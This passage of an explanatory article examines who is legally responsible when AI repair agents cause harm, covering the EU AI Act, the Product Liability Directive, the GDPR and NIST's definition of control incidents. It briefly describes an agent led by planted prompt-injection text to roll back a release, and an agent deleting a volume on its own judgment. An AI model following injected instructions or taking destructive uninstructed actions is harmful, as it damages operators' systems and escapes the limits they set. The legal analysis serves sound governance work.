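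An agent that repairs the network carrying emergency calls is harder to classify. The Act treats a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health or safety, which might cover this agent. However, the recitals focus on direct protection, which suggests a narrower reading. The operator should get legal advice before deployment and record the reasons for its classification.

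The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

From those dates, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in automatic logging and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand, override and stop it. The operator must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act allows fully autonomous mode because it doesn't require a person to approve each action, but the provider would have to show that its safeguards suit the risk.

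### Who is responsible for a harmful repair

At least three companies may contribute to a harmful repair: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built the agent around it, and the operator that connected it to live systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility for agent security by what each party controls. It says model developers should work on resistance to prompt injection and anticipate likely uses, while operators should isolate the agent, limit its permissions, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate. Makers of tools and of the software around the model are responsible for their own layers. This division is reasonable because it assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm, though the Forum's members gain from spreading responsibility widely.

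The attacker is most to blame for the rollback at 02:10. The model developer supplied a model that treated the planted text as true, the vendor passed a visitor's unsanitised username to the model, and the shop forgot to mark the release as a security fix. Any of these three might have prevented the rollback.

This division doesn't settle who owes compensation. If the repair exposes customers' data, the shop remains responsible to them and to the data protection authority under the GDPR, whoever built the agent. The shop's claim against the vendor depends largely on their contract, and software contracts often cap what a vendor must pay.

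The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. If an agent at a storage service destroyed a person's private photographs, that person might have a claim, but a shop that lost its order database would not.

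Under the AI Act, an operator that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a vendor's legal duties. A data centre could do this by connecting a general repair agent to its fire controls.

### User error or product defect

One argument for treating a bad repair as user error is that the operator decides which accounts the agent may use. Only the operator knows that a certain volume holds live orders or that a colleague closed a port on purpose. An engineer or a script with the same permissions could do the same damage, as Amazon argued after the Kiro interruption. Vendors also warn customers that models make mistakes. If vendors had to pay for every bad repair, they might withdraw useful features or charge much more for them.

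A reckless repair is arguably a product defect, because vendors sell these agents mainly to choose repairs for faults that nobody foresaw. Customers can't inspect or correct the model. Vendors also choose the defaults, and can easily foresee that a customer will mistakenly accept one, such as Autonomous mode on Azure SRE Agent's response plans. The missing authorisation check in the same product was clearly a defect, since no customer could have repaired it.

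Responsibility for an agent's failure is better judged by who had a practical way to prevent the harm. If the product offered a narrower permission and explained it clearly, but the operator ignored it, most of the responsibility belongs to the operator. If no such control existed, or the default contradicted the vendor's own advice, more of it belongs to the vendor. The hardest case is an agent that makes a confident but wrong diagnosis within well-chosen permissions, and the operator and vendor should agree in advance how to share that loss.

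Investigators will also need evidence of what the agent read, because the command alone might not show whether the agent was following injected instructions or acting on its own. In their October 2026 practices, NIST and its partner agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. According to the National Law Review, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed. The planted rollback would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while an agent's own decision to delete a volume could fall within it.

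The vendor may hold the only full record of the model's input. Before buying, the shop should secure a right to that record, advance notice of model changes, and a commitment that updates will not increase the agent's autonomy without the shop's consent.
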